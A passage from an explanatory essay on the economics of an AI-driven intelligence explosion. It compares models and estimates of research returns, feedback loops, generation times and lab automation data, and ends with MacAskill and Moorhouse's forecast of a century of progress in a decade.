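No computer can do an infinite amount of research, so the equation must stop describing reality before the fifteenth month, though it may be useful until then. Ord compares it with exponential growth, which describes the early spread of a population well even though crowding eventually stops the growth. In the example, *A* has risen a billionfold after 13 months, and fixed hardware would probably have reached some limit by then. The model should be read as predicting that progress will speed up for as long as the equation holds.

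Some measures could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. For example, the average time between an AI system's failures would become infinite if the system became perfectly reliable. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, but the system might still be poor at other things.

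### Is the return high enough for software?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied the condition to AI software. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research, so no human tasks remained to cap progress, and concluded that *r* could well be high enough for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then asked how fast the acceleration would be and when it would end.

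One estimate starts from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It then adjusts this figure step by step to fit AI research on fixed hardware.

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
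| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The estimated range around the final figure runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 per cent chance that *r* is above one. Only the first figure is a direct measurement, and it comes from a different kind of AI. The second step doubles the estimate, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Without that step, the calculation gives an *r* of 0.6, and progress would slow down.

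Davidson and Houlden check their estimate by counting only improvements in how efficiently a model runs, which gives an *r* of 1 to 2. This agrees less well with their main figure than it appears to, because the check omits the last three steps in the table, which would lower *r* to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for an *r* above one therefore relies heavily on the assumption that more capable AI researchers are worth much more than additional copies.

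Their *r* also allows for the fixed supply of experimental compute. They assume that research labour and compute count equally and that the elasticity of substitution σ between them is one, so doubling the labour alone raises research effort by 41 per cent. At their central values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, this halves *r* from 2.4 to 1.2. If σ were below one, *r* would fall further as labour became plentiful.

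### How fast and how far

The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to speed up only about eightfold at first, with a range from 2 to 32. Their equation gives a higher figure of 15, with faster thinking multiplying progress by 5.5 and the extra copies by 2.8. The copies contribute less because they duplicate one another's work.

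Other methods gave similar or larger figures. Five AI researchers' estimates of the overall effect implied a speed-up of 10, and their separate estimates of its sources implied a speed-up of 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central figure because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements. In their units, software has recently been doubling about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to 11 days.

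Davidson and Houlden also need to know how much room for improvement remains. They estimate that a person learns over 30 years with about 10²⁴ computing operations, and suppose that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for a range from 100 to a million times. Human learning is itself far from ideal, because people see little data relevant to their work, neurons send signals slowly, and knowledge can't be copied directly from one brain to another. They guess that software could eventually be between 10,000 and 10 billion times as efficient as the brain.

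Together these ranges leave room for a gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The effective compute used to train AI, which combines more hardware with better software, has recently grown tenfold a year, so they equate this gain to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They describe this as the most uncertain part of the model, and even the lowest figure is far above the largest gain they could find in Epoch AI's data, which was 100-fold over three years. As software improves, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

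With every input at its central value, *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below one after a sixth of the distance, or less than two years' worth of progress. The feedback loop raises the pace by less than a third before the slowdown begins. Nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, which depends on the labour AI supplies on the first day. If *r* started at 3.6, progress would keep accelerating for more than 70 per cent of the distance.

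Davidson and Houlden draw each input at random from its range and repeat the simulation many times. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to hardware, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. The last column below shows what their range of initial speed-ups would give if the pace stayed constant after the jump.

| Progress at recent rates | Time it takes | Chance in their simulation | Chance at a constant pace |
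|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Their main result is that AI will probably make more than three years of progress in one year, but probably not more than ten. The result would be much the same without feedback, because it follows from assuming that full automation speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32. The feedback loop matters for shorter, faster bursts. It doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, and ten years' progress in four months could not happen without it.

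Davidson and Houlden think that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but not 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. Three years is roughly the time between the first ChatGPT and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten. In a more gradual version of the simulation, in which AI takes over research over five years while hardware grows, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. That version starts further from the limits and with a higher *r*, which probably explains the difference.

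One objection is that a new AI model can take months to train, however quickly researchers find the ideas for it. Davidson and Houlden reply that a laboratory can use some of its software gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. In their calculation, training time must halve each time the pace doubles, which uses one additional doubling of software. At *r* = 2.5, the pace would then double after six software doublings instead of five.

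This change hardly affects the results. The chance of three years' progress in one year is 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without it. Retraining doesn't lower the chance, because the rule also lets the laboratory lengthen its training runs again when progress slows, and so build better models. However, the reply assumes that training can become much shorter. If a run takes three months and the pace rises eightfold, training the next model must take about 11 days.

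### Loops that need each other

A simulation of software alone leaves out other technologies that AI could improve. AI researchers could design better chips, and those chips could run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives its authors' rough judgments of the odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The authors think acceleration is even more likely when all three loops operate, because each can help the others.

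In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this help mathematically. They allow for any number of research sectors that use one another's technology and add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and some of that output pays for more research. Weitzman's model of recombined ideas had a similar loop, since its research budget grew with the economy.

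Two sectors are enough to show how the condition works. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software makes AI research labour more productive, and the extra research eventually improves software by a further 0.8 per cent and chips by 0.3 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in chips leads to further improvements of 0.4 per cent in software and 0.6 per cent in chips. A matrix can hold all four effects, with the effects on software in the top row:

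$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each sector's effect on itself is below one, so neither could keep accelerating alone. The next table starts with a 1 per cent improvement in both sectors and shows the improvements that each round of research produces.

| Round | Software alone | Chips alone | Software, linked | Chips, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.60% | 1.20% | 0.90% |
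| 2 | 0.64% | 0.36% | 1.32% | 0.90% |
| 3 | 0.51% | 0.22% | 1.42% | 0.94% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 0.08% | 1.60% | 1.04% |

With the links, improvements that would otherwise die away eventually grow by about 6 per cent a round. This growth factor, 1.06, is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, and progress accelerates when it is above one. If chips helped software half as much, so that 0.4 fell to 0.2, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.96 and the improvements would shrink by about 4 per cent a round.

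The test is simpler when neither of two sectors can accelerate alone: the product of the two cross-effects (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) must exceed the product of the amounts by which the sectors fall short of one (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). If one sector only just falls short, small cross-effects are therefore enough. For example, if software's effect on itself were 0.95 and chips' effect on themselves only 0.2, the product of the cross-effects would only need to exceed 0.04.

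In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The six years are the time until the equations reach infinity, so they don't predict when any particular technology will exist. An estimate of *r* clearly below one for software alone doesn't rule out an explosion across the whole economy.

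The eigenvalue doesn't show how long each round takes. A software improvement might be in use within weeks, while a better chip may need a new factory. If part of the feedback has to come from chips, it may arrive years later than the software calculations suggest.

### The time to go round the loop

Ord centres his analysis on this delay. He calls the time to go once round the feedback loop the generation time. The equation for *A* implicitly sets this time to zero, because in it each tiny improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, many discoveries help AI researchers only after a laboratory has trained its next model.

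Even in the mild case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, there is a large difference between AI researchers who benefit from their discoveries immediately and those who benefit only when a new model arrives every three months. This again assumes that the first doubling would take a month with immediate feedback.

| Months | *A* with immediate feedback | *A* with a new model every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
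| 6 | 170 | 10 |
| 9 | 10,200 | 34 |
| 12 | 12 million | 130 |
| 15 | infinite | 570 |

Progress in the last column accelerates. The first new model multiplies *A* by 3.0 and the fifth by 4.3. But *A* never becomes infinite, because any period contains a finite number of models and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds for any fixed generation time, however large the improvements are. The delay also matters while *A* is still finite in both columns, since after a year they differ by a factor of almost 100,000.

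For a singularity, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years. Shrinking the rounds isn't always enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. When the rounds do shrink fast enough, even a fixed addition to *A* in each round produces a singularity.

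Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the program that organises its own work in seconds, but if the model stays the same, there is soon little left to improve this way. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Davidson and Houlden's reply to the retraining objection requires training time to keep halving as progress speeds up, but Ord expects training time to reach some minimum. That could make the fastest outcomes less likely than they estimate, though it doesn't refute their simulation, which never lets software become infinite.

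If there is a minimum generation time, an intelligence explosion might follow a different path. Growth would first speed up as AI took over work from people and shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth might continue at a high but steady exponential rate, then level off as AI approached its limits. Ord warns that this could still be dangerous, since even a constant tenfold speedup in research would bring a decade of progress every year.

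On this path, the growth rate of *A* rises by the same amount every month and never reaches infinity, but observers could easily mistake an early stage for the approach to a singularity. If *A* grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, the familiar equation with constant λ and β would imply a singularity. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether an explosion will occur, because growth that looks explosive now may meet a limit later, and growth that looks slow may speed up. He still counts a measured *r* above one as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times as well.

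## Estimating the feedback loop in AI research

Most published estimates of *r*, the return to research in AI software, come from dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The central estimates that Tadepalli collects range from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of the threshold of one, so a modest error in either growth rate could change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

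### What the division can miss

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations. The method is exact if technology and effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, but it can be misleading when effort has recently sped up.

Suppose the true *r* is 1, and research effort and efficiency have both been growing by about 10 per cent a year. Research effort then starts to triple every year, so it is 27 times as large after three years. If λ and β are both 1, efficiency rises 3.4-fold in that time, and dividing its growth rate by that of research effort gives an *r* of 0.37. If they are both 0.3, efficiency rises only 1.6-fold and the estimate is 0.14. Both estimates are too low because efficiency hasn't had time to respond fully to the extra effort. Estimates for AI could be too low for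 the same reason, since AI laboratories have increased their staff very fast since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

A statistical fit could estimate λ and β separately, but it needs at least three periods of data, and more if progress is noisy. Even then, the fit may fail. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0).

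Part of the difficulty is deciding whose effort to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity, but gave up because they couldn't add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed. For chess programs, one could count the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow count usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from a lower base.

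Estimates for AI have the same problem. Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency growth is about 2.5 times a year, and he lists several growth rates for research inputs. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by each of these gives very different results.

| What counts as research effort | Yearly growth | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of frontier laboratories | 2.4 times | 1.1 |
| The same staff plus experimental compute | 3.2 times | 0.8 |
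| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.2 times | about 4 |

Software also improves in jumps. The chess program Stockfish gained efficiency in small steps for years, then improved sharply in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Tadepalli reports that Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for computer chess at 0.83, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. They found that such estimates change substantially with a modeller's assumptions about random variation in progress.

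### How fast efficiency grows

The other quantity in the division is at least as uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed. Most components changed this by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the inventions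 partly overlap. Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

The rest of the 22,000 seems to come from inventions that help large models more than small ones. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 at that scale by learning to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and 88 per cent of the total, measured in doublings, depends on scale.

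For someone training small models, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law brings in a decade.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* reaches the opposite conclusion about scale. It tests equations in which newer algorithms benefit more from extra computation, finds the effect negligible and leaves it out of the main results. But published models became larger as their algorithms improved, so it is hard to separate the two with a statistical fit. Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time, but their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and they may not have found the best settings for LSTMs. Their main finding still holds when the measured difference in scaling between the two designs is changed by 25 per cent.

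Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, that include improvements made after the main training. Tadepalli prefers to measure the cost of *running* a model at a fixed score on a science test, since this determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can support. After allowing for better hardware, models became about 3.2 times more efficient to run each year, though this figure comes from a few freely available models over 19 months. The last column shows the *r* each rate would give if research effort tripled every year.

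| Efficiency measure | Yearly gain | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| All training, highest estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |
| All training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Running a model at a fixed test score | 3.2 times | 1.1 |
| Main training, fitted to published models | 2.7 times | 0.9 |
| Main training, traced to inventions, large models | 2.1 times | 0.7 |
| Main training, traced to inventions, small models | 1.3 times | 0.25 |
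| Main training, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.08 |

### Progress on computers that stop growing

A software intelligence explosion would take place on fixed hardware, so it matters whether past gains relied on growing hardware. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which a developer invents nothing and trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year with more computation. The developer's efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The apparent growth would stop if the amount of computation stopped increasing.

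A laboratory with fixed hardware would not necessarily be limited to the slow progress of small models. If a laboratory with 2023's computers had still been using LSTMs, inventing the Transformer would have given it the whole factor of 352 at once. A frontier laboratory that stopped buying chips would still have enormous computers, so it could also benefit from a new design that works best at large scale.

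Finding that design would be harder, though. Laboratories test most ideas on small models, where an idea that helps greatly at full scale may look unremarkable or even harmful. A laboratory whose computing power is growing can run larger tests each year, but one with fixed computing power would have to run fewer tests to make each one larger. The next great improvement might work only on machines bigger than any that laboratory has.

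Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest this may be because laboratories expected to have more computing power every year and so had little reason to look for methods that suited a fixed amount. If computing power stopped growing, researchers (or AI systems working for them) could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Researchers can't tell from past progress how many such methods there are to find.

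### Three links in the loop

Even a correct *r* isn't enough to predict whether AI research is speeding itself up today. The condition that *r* must exceed one assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling its efficiency doubles research effort. At present, people do much of the work, and nobody knows how much more research a laboratory gets from a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

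$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first of the three factors is the familiar return to research. The second, ε_{R,C}, is how much research effort rises when AI capability (*C*) rises. The third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. If the product of the three exceeds one, progress speeds up even when outside inputs are fixed.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across models, doubling training computation is associated with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, which makes the third link about 6.5 in their units. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the first link, they assume efficiency is tripling every year. They set *r* at one because staff at the leading laboratories and the world's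 stock of AI chips have been growing at about the same rate.

They have almost no evidence for the second link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be to sustain the feedback loop. Each ECI point would have to increase research effort by one divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent. If a model that scores one point higher does this, algorithms eventually become 15 per cent more efficient than they would have been. That gain is worth about one more ECI point, so the process can repeat. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if that upgrade alone had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

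One rough estimate of the real figure uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that accompanied the first version of the company's coding agent in February 2025, when the gain was not clearly above zero. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, a one-point improvement from outside leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, then 0.18, and the total approaches 2.3 points. AI therefore more than doubles the effect of the outside improvement, but the feedback still fades.

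This calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say. The engineers were asked about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. The conclusion also changes under other assumptions that the evidence can't rule out.

| Assumption | Effort gained per ECI point | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| Their calculation | 9% | 15% |
| The real gain is twofold | 4% | 15% |
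| People account for only a third of research inputs | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |

The second row uses the upper end of the self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers. The third row accounts for computing power staying fixed when engineers work faster. If salaries are a third of research spending and labour can replace computing power fairly easily (σ = 1), a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 60 per cent.

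The fourth row may be the most important, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the second link is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI research is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration but could enter one soon.

The last row is harder to believe. Training compute has been growing four- or fivefold a year, and if algorithms were also becoming ten times as efficient each year, their own figures would predict a rise of about 25 ECI points a year. The 16-point gain between the two Claude models took at least a year. Unless Anthropic's training compute grew much more slowly than the industry's, either the tenfold rate or the 6.5 figure is too high.

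The second link can also be estimated without relying on self-reported productivity. Studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies suggest that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, a point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. For a point to raise research effort by 15 per cent, the laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget this way. But the estimate of the trade-off is old and combines two studies of different tasks, and laboratories don't publish the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI researchers.

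### Faster on some things and not on others

The ECI combines many abilities in one number, but the feedback loop depends only on those that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and contrast them with broad capabilities, which are valuable in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate even if broad ones do not.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20 per cent less time than the last, starting at one month. Each doubling makes AI better at writing fast code by the same amount, but improves its other abilities only half as much as the previous doubling did. Coding ability then improves faster with each doubling, while the other abilities grow by 1 point a month during the first doubling, about 0.6 during the second and 0.4 during the third. People outside the laboratory see AI progress slowing down even though the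 feedback loop is working.

Acceleration could be limited to some abilities if the others depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. For example, a computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it takes much longer to learn whether a business plan was sensible. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, though they expect it to include much of mathematics and coding. It could also spread to other abilities if an AI that is very good at optimisation discovered, for example, how to learn a new job from far fewer examples.

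Acceleration could also be temporary, because AI may be good at improving only some of the algorithms used in AI. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. A further tenfold improvement adds only 9 per cent, and no improvement to that process alone can more than double the efficiency of training. An observer who measured all three links correctly during the first tenfold improvement might find that their product exceeds one, but the acceleration would still end unless AI learned to improve the other process.

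The easier processes are probably those where a test costs little, such as making an existing model run faster. The effect resembles the limited reach of AI agents in the apple-picking model, but here the gains fade because the other process takes up a growing share of the cost.

### More tasks and cheaper labour

Tadepalli objects to counting all research in the same units, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds it implausible that either the students or a million copies of a weak AI would do better than Radford.

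He uses the task model of research instead. In this model, AI speeds up research by taking over more tasks, which he calls capability, and by getting more done per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. An AI that writes better code with the same computing power counts as more efficient, because the task was already automated.

He shows that a software intelligence explosion requires AI both to take on more tasks and to become more efficient. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people and computers running AI equivalent to 900 more. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, research effort can't exceed that of 1,000 people, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. If AI's efficiency grows without limit but it can never do more than 90 per cent of the tasks, the remaining human tasks limit total effort to 370 times that of the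 original staff (at σ = 0.61). In both cases, ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stops growing, so progress eventually slows.

Each kind of improvement has its own return to research, and both returns must exceed one:

$$r_E = \frac{g_E}{g_R} \qquad r_C = \frac{g_C}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here *g_E* is the growth rate of efficiency, and *g_C* is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. Dividing by 1 − σ accounts for how much each newly automated task relieves the shortage of human work. The rates are continuous, so a growth rate of 0.92 a year means multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

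Tadepalli calculates efficiency growth as a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models and a sixth to each of three estimates based on training, including Gundlach and colleagues' small gain that doesn't depend on scale. The average is 0.92. Staff at the leading laboratories grew at 0.86, and dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

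Whether the result is above or below one depends on the weights. Putting all the weight on the cost of running models would give 1.36, and putting it all on the scale-independent gain would give 0.1. Staff growth is also measured from late 2022, which doesn't match the period of any of the four estimates.

The capability return takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task up to that length and no longer ones. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power.

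He then estimates how much work lies in long tasks by fitting a Pareto tail to the time people took on METR's test tasks. He finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining work. Combining these figures gives a capability return of 3.45.

That looks well above one, but the tail is fitted to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the fit includes all tasks that took more than one hour, each doubling automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to 1.4. If instead σ is 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, the return falls to 1.9. With both changes, it is about 0.8.

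Tadepalli tests such variations by drawing all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Return | Central calculation | Simulated median | Middle 95% of draws | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The simulated median for capability is well below 3.45 because the central calculation uses values of σ and the tail towards the high end of their ranges. In 49 per cent of draws, both returns exceed one. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges reflect only what people have published.

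He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, because it is in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether a draw accelerates, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerates, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do.

The model covers only AI's contribution to research labour. It leaves out experimental compute, which might hold back progress even if both returns were high. AI might also become much better than people at choosing what to study, which the model includes only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

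### Why the two papers disagree

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, while Tadepalli finds it at the threshold. They use similar values for the return to research, 1 in one paper and 1.07 in the other, but reach different results because they apply them to different periods. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort a better model adds today, when people still supply most of it. Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if AI keeps taking over tasks at its recent pace.

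In his model, once AI can do a large enough share of tasks, its labour adds to that of people. If a laboratory has 100 people and AI equivalent to 10 more, making the AI 1 per cent more efficient raises total effort by only 0.09 per cent. If the AI is equivalent to 900 people, the same improvement raises effort by 0.9 per cent. With an efficiency return of 1.07, the strength of the feedback loop is about 0.1 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The loop's strength exceeds one only when AI supplies more than 14 times as much labour as people. If the limit is instead the range of tasks AI can do, automating more of them could bring a temporary acceleration sooner.

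The two results are therefore compatible, since the loop could be weak in 2026 and strong later. But each has a weakness that the other avoids. Cunningham and colleagues rely on a survey about past models, which may be a poor guide to the next ones. Tadepalli infers the automated share from test tasks and assumes that laboratories put AI to its best use as soon as it can do the work.

### What the laboratories report

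Anthropic has published a more direct measure of automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026). According to Tadepalli, the paper divides the company's research and development on models into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. The share of this work that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

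The index doesn't measure speed. In the task model, automating 26 per cent of the work can multiply research effort by at most 1.35 at σ = 0, or 2.2 at σ = 0.61. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace, which is roughly what the model would predict. Claude may also speed up work that it doesn't lead, which the index would miss. Anthropic produced the ratings with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude has taken over.

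The index does allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability return. On his central figures, the work that only people can do should shrink by about 70 per cent in six months. In Anthropic's index, the work that Claude doesn't lead shrank by only about a quarter. Using that slower rate in his formula would lower the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8. The comparison is imperfect because the index counts what Claude actually leads, and a company may take months to hand over work that its AI can already do. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the capability return is as far above one as his central figure suggests.

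Other reports measure the use of AI more than its effect. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more discovery. Surveys measure how productive people feel. METR surveyed technical workers in general and found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and found a fourfold gain, so the difference could reflect the people, the models or optimism. In another Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made a better research decision than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Research judgment is supposed to remain a human role, but the comparison doesn't measure how much faster a project finishes when AI makes the decisions.

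In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam is sceptical that progress has sped up, and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the extra coding has not yet made the models much better at research. But a test of models working by themselves doesn't measure how much they help the people who use them, so flat scores don't rule out the possibility that the models are speeding up the laboratory's work.

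OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The increase also means that research effort may have grown much faster than the threefold rate they assume, which would lower *r*. But OpenAI did not report the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of what a better model is worth, only the second rise would bring the loop near the 15 per cent threshold.

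## What the models forecast for science

Faster AI research speeds up the rest of science only if the resulting AI systems can also do research in other fields, such as drug discovery and materials science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that if they can, AI would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They expect that within 20 years AI will contribute as much thinking to research as all human researchers combined, and their decade starts soon after that point.

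### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which they take from Bloom and colleagues' work on the whole US economy. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, so technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year, or by a factor of 3.5 over a century.

In their conservative scenario, computing power for training new models has stopped growing by the time of parity, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Computing power for running AI still doubles every year, and software becomes 2.5 times as efficient. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. If technology starts at 1, the equation gives

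$$A(t)^{\beta} = 1 + \beta g_0 \, \frac{e^{\lambda g_R t} - 1}{\lambda g_R}$$

where *g*₀ is the starting growth rate of technology (0.0125) and *g_R* is the continuous growth rate of effort (1.61, which means fivefold a year).

| Years after parity | Research effort | Technology | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 1.02 times | 2 |
| 3 | 125 times | 1.3 times | 21 |
| 5 | 3,125 times | 2.8 times | 81 |
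| 10 | 9.8 million times | 33 times | 280 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse report a slightly larger improvement of 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. They also estimate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require a 600- to 1,000-fold increase in effort. If effort grew steadily, it would have to rise about 2,700-fold. Neither difference matters much because effort rises 10-million-fold in the scenario.

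The forecast also holds under quite pessimistic inputs. If AI copies duplicated each other's work so much that λ fell to 0.4, with β unchanged, the decade would still bring about 110 years of progress. If software improved by only 9 per cent a year, as in the lowest estimate for AI training, growth in computing power would still bring 98 years of progress. More optimistic inputs increase progress much less than they increase effort. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year and ends up 10 million times higher than in the conservative one, but the decade brings about 660 years of progress, little more than twice the conservative figure.

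### When thinking isn't enough

All these results assume that more thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two ways it might not.

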